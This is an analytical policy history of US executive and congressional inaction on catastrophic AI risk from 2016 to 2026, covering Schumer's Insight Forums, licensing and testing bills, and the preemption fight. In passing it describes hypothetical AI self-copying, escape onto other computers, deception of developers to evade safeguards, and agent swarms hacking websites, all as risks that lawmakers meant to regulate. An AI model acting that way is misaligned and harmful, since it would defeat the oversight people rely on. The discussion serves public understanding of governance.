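Using emergency powers on the AI of the time would arguably have been premature. In 2016 the most famous system was Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which could only play the board game Go. The models of 2020 could write fluent text but were far from able to run a cyberattack or design a weapon unaided. Even Baker, who wanted the government to take the DPA seriously, thought its most drastic powers were better suited to a war or a rival's breakthrough. A president might have believed that AI would eventually be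 dangerous and still have seen no reason to act yet.

I would accept this for the strong measures. It would be unreasonable to infer disbelief from Obama not licensing AI models, or from Trump not requiring developers to report on theirs.

But it works less well for small measures such as a survey or a request for information, which are meant to find out whether stronger ones are necessary.

Presidents did not always wait for an emergency before using strong powers over AI. On October 7, 2022, three days after OSTP released the Blueprint, Biden's Commerce Department used an existing export-control law to restrict exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Officials were mainly concerned about China's military. They were willing to impose large costs on American companies because of what a rival might do with AI, while asking almost nothing of the companies building frontier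 models in the United States.

If officials were only waiting for more capable models, they should have been watching for signs of them. In 2016 the council had suggested milestones to look for, including progress in transfer learning, where a system applies what it learned on one task to very different ones. It gave the example of a model that learns to translate English into Spanish and can then quickly learn to write poetry in Russian.

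In May 2020, OpenAI described GPT-3, a model that could translate, write verse and answer questions without separate training for each task. Vought's final guidance came out almost six months later and still dealt only with narrow AI.

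## Schumer's AI Insight Forums

Before 2023, only a few members of Congress, such as Portman and Peters, had taken an interest in AI catastrophe. On June 21, 2023, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat, announced that he would bring experts to Congress to discuss AI, including how to guard against doomsday scenarios. The majority leader largely decides which bills reach the Senate floor, so no other senator was better placed to get a bill on catastrophic risk considered.

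### The SAFE Innovation framework

Schumer made the announcement in a speech at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a national security think tank, where he set out what he called the SAFE Innovation framework (CSIS, 2023). SAFE stands for security, accountability, foundations and explainability. Security meant keeping AI out of the hands of hostile governments and groups, and protecting workers from losing their jobs to it. Accountability covered problems such as racial bias in hiring, harm to children and the use of artists' work without payment. Foundations meant democracy, especially elections, and explainability meant a user's ability to find out why an AI system gave a particular answer.

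The framework was a list of aims and questions rather than a draft law. Schumer said the dangers of AI in the wrong hands "could be extreme", and he named the risk of being unable to manage the technology at all. But he spent much longer on jobs and elections, and he called innovation the "North Star" of the plan. He argued for safety partly because people who thought AI unsafe would stifle or stop it. In July, according to Axios' *Schumer, humbled by AI, crafts crash course for Senate*, his biggest concerns included deepfakes that destroy faith in democracy and a public backlash to shut AI down. A senator could hold both concerns without believing in an AI catastrophe.

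### Why forums instead of hearings

At an ordinary committee hearing, each senator questions the witnesses for about five minutes, often on a different issue from the previous senator. Schumer thought this was too slow for AI, which would have changed by the time Congress acted. He also said that Congress had little past legislation on AI to build on, and that even experts weren't sure what questions policymakers should ask. He wanted people who disagreed to argue around a table and do "years of work in a matter of months". The committees would still hold hearings and write the bills. Asked how long legislation would take, Schumer said months, rather than weeks or years.

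Schumer was mainly describing a Congress that didn't know enough yet. Axios reported that one purpose of the forums was to let senators ask basic questions without fear of looking ignorant. Both accounts suggest inattention more than gridlock or disbelief, at least among most senators in mid-2023. But the forums may not have been necessary, since Axios also noted that recent hearings on AI, including on its serious risks, had been fairly well received.

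Schumer organized the forums with Senators Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and Mike Rounds and Todd Young, Republicans from South Dakota and Indiana. Over the summer, the four senators held three briefings for their colleagues, the last of them classified. They then invited company executives, investors, academics, union leaders and advocates to nine forums closed to the press and the public. The four senators moderated, and participants could submit written statements beforehand.

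The organizers' two descriptions of the format are hard to reconcile. According to VentureBeat, Schumer said in July that the experts would talk to one another while senators and their staffs "just listen". But Rounds told NBC News, in *Senators voice skepticism about Schumer's AI summit*, that closing the doors would prevent grandstanding and make lawmakers comfortable asking about a subject they might not know well. At the first forum, senators in the audience could not ask the participants questions.

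The table draws on the record of dates, guests and senators kept by Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*.

| Date in 2023 | Subject | Participants | Senators known to have attended, besides the four hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 13 | Opening session | 22 | More than 60, counting the hosts |
| October 24 | Innovation | 21 | At least 3 |
| November 1 | Workforce | 15 | No figure |
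| November 1 | High-impact uses, such as finance and health | 16 | No figure |
| November 8 | Elections and democracy | 18 | 11 across the day's two forums |
| November 8 | Privacy and liability | 16 | (see above) |
| November 29 | Transparency and copyright | 19 | 5 |
| December 6 | Risk, alignment and doomsday scenarios | 17 | 2 |
| December 6 | National security | 21 | 5 |

Guests at the first and best-known forum included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Bill Gates, and union and civil rights leaders. Schumer told reporters outside that he had asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI and that every participant had raised a hand, according to Senate Democrats' transcript, *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*. He also said some of them had brought up doomsday scenarios.

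The show of hands is weak evidence of agreement, because a role for government could mean very different things. Some participants wanted a new AI agency, while others preferred to rely on existing bodies such as NIST. The leaders present also did not seem to be in a hurry. Schumer told reporters that the European Union had gone too fast, according to the Washington Examiner's *Schumer claims ‘some consensus’ on AI legislation*. Musk said the sequence of events would not be "jumping in at the deep end and making rules" (The Washington Times, 2023).

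The next six forums were mostly about other subjects, though people with strong views on catastrophic risk attended some of them. The guests on October 24 included Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute had published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who had just published a manifesto against slowing AI down. Biden signed Executive Order 14110 six days later. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist who attended the fourth forum, told Miller that the order had no effect on the discussion there.

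### The forum on doomsday scenarios

The eighth forum, on December 6, was titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers want. In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) said that he and Young would lead an hour on the risks, and Rounds and Heinrich would then lead an hour on solutions. He asked whether AI could surpass the smartest humans or make it easier to create a deadly new pathogen. He also asked how many breakthroughs remained before superintelligent AI, and whether other countries would follow if the United States slowed its development. He said the goal was to seriously consider "what guardrails, if any" should prevent long-term harm.

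The 17 participants disagreed widely. They included Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award in computer science for work on the methods behind modern AI, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who studies how to keep AI under human control. Anthropic and OpenAI each sent a senior researcher. The others included the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng, the head of a biosecurity consultancy and a representative of the AFL-CIO, the country's main federation of unions. Tammy Baldwin and Alex Padilla were the only senators there apart from the hosts, although Miller reports that more guests and congressional staff attended than usual.

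Schumer began by giving each participant up to 30 seconds to state a "p(doom)" and a "p(hope)", their probabilities that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would turn out disastrously or well. Malo Bourgon, the chief executive of MIRI, gave a p(doom) in the double digits but thought the exact number didn't matter because anything in that range was unacceptably high. Russell objected that doom was a decision, not something to forecast. Several participants gave a p(doom) of zero. Russell told Miller that these were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in AI, though this is one participant's account of a private meeting.

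The written statements are a better record of the arguments. The *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023) argued that developers would probably soon build systems better than people at most cognitive tasks, and that progress would not stop at the human level. Once researchers automated chess, for example, machines quickly and permanently surpassed the best players. Bourgon expected the same for tasks such as doing science, manipulating people and planning how to gain power.

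The second part of Bourgon's argument is that developers don't really understand why a model does what it does and can't reliably give it the goals they want, because they train it on data instead of designing its inner workings. A system more capable than people could be dangerous without hating them, just as humans have driven many species to extinction by pursuing goals that conflicted with the animals' survival. Bourgon said that existing systems posed no such threat, but that the most likely result of building smarter-than-human AI before solving alignment was human extinction.

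Bourgon's recommendations were much stronger than anything Congress had considered before 2023. He wanted a federal office to license frontier AI development. Until it existed, developers would have to test for dangerous capabilities and report the results to the Commerce Department's new AI Safety Institute, which could halt development in a national security emergency. He also asked for a registry of advanced AI chips, more money to enforce export controls, and eventually an international agreement to keep the most powerful chips in a small number of monitored data centers.

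Hodan Omaar, a policy analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, objected to talk of "God-like AI", a phrase from a widely read newspaper article. In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, Omaar (2023) argued that such talk frightened people more than it informed them. She compared it with the earlier fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator in Europe, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. The collider did not do so, and she thought that halting physics research over that fear would have been a mistake.

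The comparison is not very reassuring. Physicists could point out that cosmic rays had hit the Earth at higher energies for billions of years without destroying it, but nobody had comparable evidence about machines more capable than people.

Though a skeptic, Omaar thought the most urgent need was to understand the possible threats better, since experts disagreed and policymakers could not tell which of them were right. She proposed an institute modeled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, which would define AGI, develop tests for it and plan what to do if someone built it. AI companies could take part voluntarily, and whistleblowers could report to it. Obama's science council had made a similar recommendation in 2016, suggesting that someone watch for milestones on the way to general AI. On Bourgon's view, such an institute might raise the alarm too late, because the dangerous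 system would already exist. But it was an inexpensive measure of the kind Congress often passes.

Bengio and Russell wanted developers to prove that a system was safe, as drug companies must with a new medicine. In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) proposed requiring this proof before a potentially catastrophic model was fully trained, and giving a regulator an off-switch. He called Executive Order 14110 an important first step, but noted that it imposed no controls. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) suggested starting with a few "red lines". Any system that copied itself, broke into other computers or gave away classified information would have to come off the market immediately.

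Casado (2023), a partner at Andreessen's investment firm, took the other extreme in *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, listing "AI doomerism" among the greatest risks of the AI era. He argued that people predicting the end of humanity had little or no data, and that licensing would protect large companies from startups, hold back open-source AI and help China catch up. Some of this deserved an answer, especially the point about large companies. But he also told the senators that the AI industry had solved the problem of explaining how its models reach their conclusions. That was wrong, and it contradicted what Bengio, Bourgon and Russell told them.

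Another dispute was over which dangers deserved the Senate's time. Okezue Bell, president of the youth advocacy group Fidutam, told Miller that this was among the most contentious topics of the day. Fidutam's *AI Insight Forum Statement* argued that dealing with current harms would contribute to long-term safety. Even if that is true, discrimination and loss of control may need different laws.

### What the senators said afterwards

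Schumer told reporters that the panelists had taken a calmer approach than the public debate, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*. Young said it would be easy to sort risks into "doomsday level" and "not doomsday level", but that there were many gradations in between. He wanted a vocabulary and a method for measuring them. In the reported remarks, neither senator dismissed the risk or endorsed a particular rule.

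Rounds said it was time for the committees to step in and say what interested them. Schumer wanted them to begin writing and introducing bills in early 2024, which was already later than the June estimate of "months" had suggested.

### The roadmap of May 2024

The four hosts, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published their conclusions on May 15, 2024, in a 31-page document called *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*. They asked the government to reach at least $32 billion a year in spending on non-defense AI innovation as soon as possible. The figure came from the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The group also wanted emergency funding to close the gap between existing spending and that target.

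The recommendations on catastrophic risk were much less definite. The group encouraged companies to test their systems in detail and not to release any that failed to meet industry standards. It asked the relevant Senate committees to consider rules based on what a model can do, and to work out when the government should require testing before release. It did not recommend requiring such tests now or propose licensing.

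The roadmap discusses AGI in its section on national security. The group wrote that there was great uncertainty about AGI and no agreed definition of it. It asked committees to define AGI, estimate how likely it was and how dangerous it would be, and then develop a policy based on the answers. The advice was sensible, but senators could have given it before the forums began. Participants in the eighth forum had proposed several specific ways to deal with the danger, and the roadmap recommended none of the strongest.

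The group was more specific about weapons and foreign rivals. It supported funding for federal work on chemical, biological and nuclear threats that AI could worsen, and for testing models at the agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. It suggested that committees work out when to restrict exports of powerful AI systems, and when a system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, as it does with nuclear secrets. Some people thought these ideas went too far, including Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, who complained that parts of the roadmap were aimed at "overhyped, unempirical apocalyptic risks".

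The hosts left the legislation to the committees. *Senators unveil plan for AI regulation, as companies race ahead*, a newspaper report from that month, described the committees as being at "drastically different stages" in understanding AI. The Rules Committee was the quickest. In the week the roadmap came out, it took up three bills on AI in elections, none of them about catastrophic risk. Schumer hoped some AI bills would pass by the end of the year, but the 118th Congress ended in January 2025 without passing a law on catastrophic AI risk.

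### The criticism and the replies

Senators from both parties objected to holding the forums behind closed doors. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, called private sessions for technology executives a terrible precedent. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, refused to attend the first forum, which he called a "giant cocktail party" for the industry. *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy* (Confino, 2023) also quotes him calling it "the biggest gathering of monopolists since the Gilded Age".

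Rounds's reply about grandstanding has some merit, since people probably do speak more frankly without cameras. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, also saw nothing wrong with bringing people together to exchange ideas. Schumer told reporters that later forums could be open (Axios, 2023), but they stayed private. The organizers published the participants' written statements, so the public could read what the experts argued but not how senators responded.

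Critics also thought industry had too much influence. About 60 percent of the people at the first forum came from prominent technology companies. That share fell as the series went on. By Miller's count, 44 of the 108 participants in the first six forums were from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from universities. The forum on national security was lopsided again, with only two civil society groups and one union among 21 participants.

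It is unclear whether industry's presence made the senators more or less concerned about catastrophic risk. Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly taken the risk seriously, while investors such as Casado denounced the idea. Some skeptics believed large companies were exaggerating the danger to get rules that would burden their smaller rivals. Participants told Miller that the eighth forum quickly rejected this theory, although Casado's statement had warned of something similar.

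The most serious charge was that the forums delayed regulation. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) collected reactions to the roadmap. In it, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who run the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the forums "a stalling tactic" that diverted the momentum for regulation into a private process. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and 52 other organizations and advocates published a rival document, which EPIC (2024) presented as a corrective to the industry's account. The document's main complaint was that the senators had committed public money to innovation without explaining how this would help or protect people (Axios, 2024).

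*The Road to Regulating AI* (Frazier, 2024) recounts Schumer's answer that the roadmap was never supposed to produce legislation, only to inform the committees that would. That is consistent with what he said in his June 2023 speech, but less consistent with his argument in the same speech that the usual process would be too slow.

The related complaint that Schumer bypassed the committees is weaker. Committees held three AI hearings the week of the first forum, and Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Commerce Committee, said the forum was speeding up her panel's work. Committees could still approve a bill on catastrophic risk in the meantime. But a chair with a bill ready had little reason to expect a floor vote before the majority leader finished consulting, so the forums may have unintentionally delayed legislation.

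Most of the critics Miller and Hendrix quoted wanted more action on discrimination, privacy, jobs or the power of large companies. Hardly any complained that the senators had done too little about extinction or loss of control. Senators who wanted to put off dealing with catastrophic risk therefore faced little organized pressure.

### What Schumer and the other senators believed

Schumer had clearly considered catastrophic risk by June 2023, so inattention can't explain his later actions. It is less clear whether he believed in the risk. The words "if any" could mean that he doubted guardrails were necessary, but they could also be a moderator's ordinary politeness toward some panelists who put the risk at zero. The end of the same statement supports the second reading, because Schumer said he hoped to spend the time on the specific policies necessary to avert long-term risks.

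Schumer's priorities are better evidence than his phrasing of how likely he thought an AI catastrophe was. A week before the eighth forum, he told reporters that one of his highest priorities for legislation was AI in elections. The presidential election was less than a year away, and deepfakes were already appearing in political advertisements. Schumer could have put elections first and still thought that a catastrophe was a real possibility, but he evidently did not think it so likely, or so close, that it had to come before everything else.

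There is much less evidence about other senators. Only two besides the hosts came to the eighth forum, compared with more than 60 senators at the first. The low turnout is weak evidence of indifference, because the first forum had Musk and Zuckerberg, and attendance had fallen for other subjects as well. Only five senators came to the national security forum that same afternoon.

The roadmap suggests that the four senators who wrote it were undecided about whether AGI could be catastrophic. They had heard the arguments and asked committees to investigate. The practical effect was similar to that of disbelief, since an undecided senator is unlikely to press for licensing.

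Disagreement within the group may also have contributed. It aimed to identify "areas of consensus", so two Democrats and two Republicans had to agree on everything in the document. One of them might have wanted mandatory testing but failed to persuade the others. Young said in late November that he had seen less disagreement over government's role than he had expected. That suggests there was no serious split, but he was talking about the participants more than his fellow hosts. The negotiations over the roadmap were private too.

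## The bills of 2023 and 2024 and where they stopped

Schumer held forums on AI but left the writing of bills to others. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley had already started work on legislation. They led the Senate Judiciary Committee's panel on privacy, technology and the law. In September 2023 they proposed requiring companies to get a license to develop the most capable AI models, but they never turned the plan into a bill.

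### The Judiciary hearings of May and July 2023

On May 16, 2023, the panel questioned Sam Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes the AI industry. Altman asked Congress to create an agency that would license models above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licenses. He also wanted safety tests, such as whether a model could copy itself or escape onto other computers, and outside auditors to check compliance. Marcus also favored an agency, and wanted a safety review before release like the one for new medicines. Montgomery disagreed and told the senators to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself.

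Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier warning that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own biggest long-term worry. Altman answered the question about jobs. He said that the industry could cause significant harm to the world only after Marcus told the senators that Altman had not described his worst fear. Blumenthal's misreading of the extinction warning looks much more like inattention than disbelief.

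The testimony at the second hearing, on July 25, was clearer. The witnesses were Dario Amodei, by then chief executive of Anthropic, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Amodei said that some steps in making a biological weapon depend on knowledge that is hard to find in textbooks or online, and that existing models could supply parts of it, though unreliably. He saw a substantial risk that within two to three years models could fill in all the missing steps, allowing many more people to attempt a large attack. Bengio and Russell talked about losing control of machines more capable than people.

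### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

The two senators announced their framework on September 8. It is about a page long and has five parts. AGORA, Georgetown University's database of AI policies, reproduces it in full as *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023).

The licensing provisions would have created an independent oversight body. To get a license, a company would have had to register information about its models and maintain programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. The body could have audited applicants and might have shared enforcement with state attorneys general. Its staff would have faced strict conflict-of-interest rules because the senators worried about regulators moving to and from the companies they oversee.

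The remaining four parts covered a lot of ground:

- Companies would be liable for harms such as privacy breaches, and people could sue them directly.
- Export controls and sanctions would keep advanced models and chips from China, Russia and other adversaries.
- Developers would disclose essential information about their training data and the limits and safety of their models, and a public database would record serious incidents.
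- Companies using AI for important decisions would have to tell people and offer a human review, with strict limits on generative AI for children.

The license requirement would have covered companies developing "sophisticated general-purpose" models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. The senators set no threshold of training compute. In September 2023 only a handful of companies could build anything like GPT-4, so the general-purpose category would have been small at first. It would have grown every year as cheaper models matched GPT-4, unless the oversight body revised the definition. The facial-recognition category would have included many companies whose products were unrelated to catastrophic risk.

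The framework does not mention catastrophe, biological weapons or loss of control, although the July hearing had covered all three. Testing before deployment might have covered these dangers, but the senators did not specify what the tests should look for or when the body should refuse a license. A member of Congress concerned only about deepfakes and harm to children could have supported the whole plan.

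Some large developers supported licensing. Altman had asked for it in May, and Microsoft had proposed it that month for highly capable models, along with "safety brakes" for AI that runs critical infrastructure. The senators borrowed that phrase but used it for consumer notices and human review. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, praised the framework at another hearing of the panel on September 12. Some outside experts were also open to licensing. The executive director of CSET had told the House Science Committee in June that a new agency might be necessary "to license AI software", and the center pointed out that someone would first have to define safety, responsibility and harm.

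IBM and the R Street Institute opposed any licensing regime. At the September 12 hearing, William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, called uncontrollable general AI science fiction. He also argued that American rules alone could not contain the technology, because models are easy to copy and many countries can build them. His point about other countries was a serious objection to the effectiveness of licensing, and supporters needed to answer it, but it gives no reason to think the danger is fictional.

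Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. The 118th Congress ended in January 2025 without one. Nobody introduced a licensing bill based on the framework, so opponents never had to block one. The reasons no bill appeared are not well documented. The senators may have concluded that licensing could not get 60 votes, or they may have been waiting for Schumer's forums to finish.

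In June 2023, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a smaller bill to make clear that Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, does not protect companies from lawsuits over generative AI. Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent that December, but Ted Cruz objected, which blocked it.

### From licensing to testing

In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a narrower bill on frontier models, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require the Energy Department, which runs the national nuclear laboratories, to set up a program to test advanced AI. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part before deploying them, or face fines of at least $1 million a day.

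The senators had given up part of their original plan. Developers would have to submit to testing, but would not have to pass a test to get permission to release a system. But the bill names the dangers that the framework left out. The program would evaluate the risk of "adverse AI incidents", which include loss of control, foreign adversaries using a system as a weapon, and serious damage to civil liberties, competition and the labor market.

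A year later, the two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote. According to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they wrote that recent hacks of public websites by swarms of AI agents had removed any lingering doubt about the havoc such agents could cause, and that industry-led evaluations were not enough. The timing was good, since several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly warned of existential risk the week before. But Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, had already signaled that the House would take up nothing on AI before a six-week recess that ran past the November elections.

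Hawley presented the bill as a modest step. He said in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it". Blumenthal urged support for the bill again at a hearing that Hawley chaired on September 30. By then Hawley was also planning a bill to make companies liable for reckless design when their agents hack other systems. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes the other Republicans at the hearing as mostly closer to President Trump's position, with Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa stressing competition with China. The testing bill had not become law by early December.

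### Six other proposals

Members introduced several other bills in 2023 and 2024 that bore on catastrophic risk. Most asked for much less than a license.

| Bill and main sponsors | Core duty | Last step in that Congress | Why it stopped there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act (April 2023; Markey, Lieu) | No federal money for AI to launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control | Referral to committee | Pentagon policy already kept a person in the loop; Congress later adopted a weaker policy statement |
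| National AI Commission Act (June 2023; Lieu, Buck, Eshoo) | A 20-member commission recommends how to regulate AI | Referral to committee | House leaders set up their own AI task force in February 2024 |
| AI and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act (July 2023; Markey, Budd) | The health department assesses whether AI could help create dangerous pathogens | Never reached the floor as a separate bill | The pandemic-preparedness law, its natural vehicle, lapsed without a full renewal |
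| AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act (November 2023; Thune, Klobuchar) | Transparency reports and self-certification for high-risk uses of AI | Commerce Committee approval, July 2024 | No floor vote before Congress ended |
| Future of AI Innovation Act (April 2024; Cantwell, Young) | Puts the AI Safety Institute into law | Commerce Committee approval, July 2024 | No floor vote before Congress ended |
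| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (December 2024; Romney) | A new Commerce Department office reviews frontier models before deployment | Referral to committee | Romney introduced it 15 days before Congress ended |

The nuclear bill is the only one of the six that forbids something outright. Its sponsors wanted to turn an existing policy into law so that a later president could not quietly drop it. Opponents could reply that the law was unnecessary, since no administration had proposed letting AI launch nuclear weapons. In the NDAA for fiscal 2025, Congress settled on a statement of policy, without any funding cutoff, that AI should not compromise the principle of human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions.

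The commission and biosecurity bills would only have required studies, of the kind Portman and Peters had obtained within six months in 2022. Both had bipartisan sponsors, and disagreement over AI does not seem to have been the main obstacle for either. The House's own task force, co-chaired by California representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, did much of what the commission would have done. The health department's assessment was probably held back by the wider failure to renew the pandemic law, a dispute mostly about other issues.

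John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, wrote the accountability bill mainly for AI systems that make or influence important decisions about people or run critical infrastructure. Companies would have certified their own compliance with standards for the riskiest uses. The bill would have done little about a general-purpose model that helps someone design a weapon, so even if it had passed, it would have only partly addressed catastrophic risk.

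Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, went further. In April 2024, he, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King sent Schumer's working group a plan for dealing with extreme risks, with four options for who should oversee the companies. Their bill followed in December, with Maggie Hassan as another sponsor. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations that are either general-purpose or designed for subjects such as biology, nuclear development or hacking. A Senate-confirmed Under Secretary of Commerce would run the new office, and eight other agencies would each lend it at least one employee.

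The proposed office is close to the imagined one used earlier to explain how a bill becomes law. The bill is also evidence of concern about extreme risks from frontier models, since its five sponsors cited testimony that the government might lack the authority to respond to them. But the bill lists only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats. It does not list loss of control, although the office would study "unforeseen challenges". The timing left no chance of passage. Romney was retiring, and the bill went to the Commerce Committee on December 19, when most senators were focused on avoiding a government shutdown before going home.

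The failure of the bill on the AI Safety Institute is the hardest to explain. The Commerce Department had set up the institute to develop tests for frontier models, and the bill would have given it a legal basis without imposing any duty on companies. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Commerce Committee, was the lead sponsor. The House Science Committee approved a similar bill in September 2024, and in October more than 60 companies, universities and nonprofits, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, asked Congress to pass the legislation, but neither bill became law.

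The department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Members of Congress tried again in 2026. Briefly's *Tech bills of the week* describes a new version from Cantwell and Todd Young that still relies on voluntary standards. In June, House Science Committee Republicans (2026) drafted text for a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" at the Commerce Department. A broader House proposal that month would also have put the existing center into law, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

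### What stopped them, and how much of it was gridlock

Lack of floor time is the most direct explanation for why the Thune–Klobuchar bill and the bill on the institute stalled. Both came out of committee at the end of July 2024, with an August recess, an election and a crowded December ahead. Schumer could have brought up either bill, but doing so would have taken days he wanted for nominations and spending bills.

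Floor time was limited, but Congress does find it for AI bills its leaders care about. In January 2026 the Senate passed a bill to let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, according to a bill tracker by the law firm Steptoe (2026). In the House, eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That same week the House passed a bill on the electricity costs of data centers.

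The bill on the institute is therefore the best example of gridlock from 2023 and 2024. Members of both parties wanted it, committees in both chambers approved a version, and much of the industry asked for it, but Congress did not pass it. The Thune–Klobuchar bill is another example, though it had much less to do with catastrophic risk. The Romney bill is harder to classify because only five senators backed it and nobody had time to find out how many more would have joined them.

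The chaos in the House, which some accounts of 2023 emphasize, explains very little about why the six bills stopped. Eight Republicans joined the Democrats to remove Speaker Kevin McCarthy on October 3, and the House could not do ordinary legislative business until it elected Johnson on October 25. But none of the six bills was waiting for a House vote, and the Senate kept working. At most, the three lost weeks further crowded the autumn schedule.

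There is also little evidence that turf disputes killed any particular bill, though they did complicate the drafting. Sponsors have never agreed on which department should be in charge. Hawley and Blumenthal chose Energy, Romney chose Commerce, and a more recent bill from Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model's shutdown. Each choice gives different committees a claim to the bill. Gridlock would mean that many members wanted a law but could not agree on whose committee should write it, and most of the AI bills of 2023 and 2024 stopped before reaching that stage.

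The effect of lobbying is hard to measure. IBM and investors such as Marc Andreessen opposed licensing, and they may have helped persuade Blumenthal and Hawley not to write a bill. But the industry did not always get what it wanted, since companies also lobbied for the bill on the institute and lost. Lobbying also works through disbelief and gridlock, by convincing members that a risk is exaggerated or by giving a leader one more reason to leave a bill off the schedule.

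The remaining explanation is disagreement about whether the risk warranted a law at all. A senator who thinks loss of control is science fiction and votes accordingly is not an example of gridlock, and neither is one who has never thought about it. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, writes that he had heard about the existential threat from AI for years and was not sure everyone in Congress had. That is one member's impression, from a state where many AI companies are based, but it fits the short list of sponsors. Lieu and Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, account for three of the six bills between them, and widespread concern in Congress should have produced more sponsors.

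### The fight over preemption

Preemption had little to do with the failures of 2023 and 2024, because states had not yet enacted laws on frontier models that Congress could override. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework even raised the possibility of giving states a role in enforcement. By 2025, preemption had become the main dispute. The House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. An attempt to put preemption into that year's NDAA also failed.

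In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, tried to trade preemption for federal safety rules. Their 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would for three years override state laws on developing AI models. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risk, including the risk of a model getting around human oversight inside the company. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

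The draft defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. This threshold is far below mass death, so the duties would also cover many accidents.

Safety groups liked parts of the draft but opposed blocking state laws in exchange for them. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn the floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control, but thought it offered too little to justify stopping states from writing their own rules. Trahan's office made a reasonable case for the draft, arguing that auditing and whistleblower rules like those in California, New York and Illinois would work better at the federal level, and that state attorneys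 general could still enforce them.

The sponsors introduced a version on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act, with three Republicans and three Democrats. It went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Developers' duties would increase with their size and include independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The drafting had advanced considerably since 2023. Companies would have to report the theft of a model, a loss of control, or a case where a model deceives its developer to get around safeguards, if this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

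Senate negotiators were working on a similar trade in September. Their draft would legally require AI companies to take reasonable steps against harm (a "duty of care") and would let the government block unsafe models. It would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

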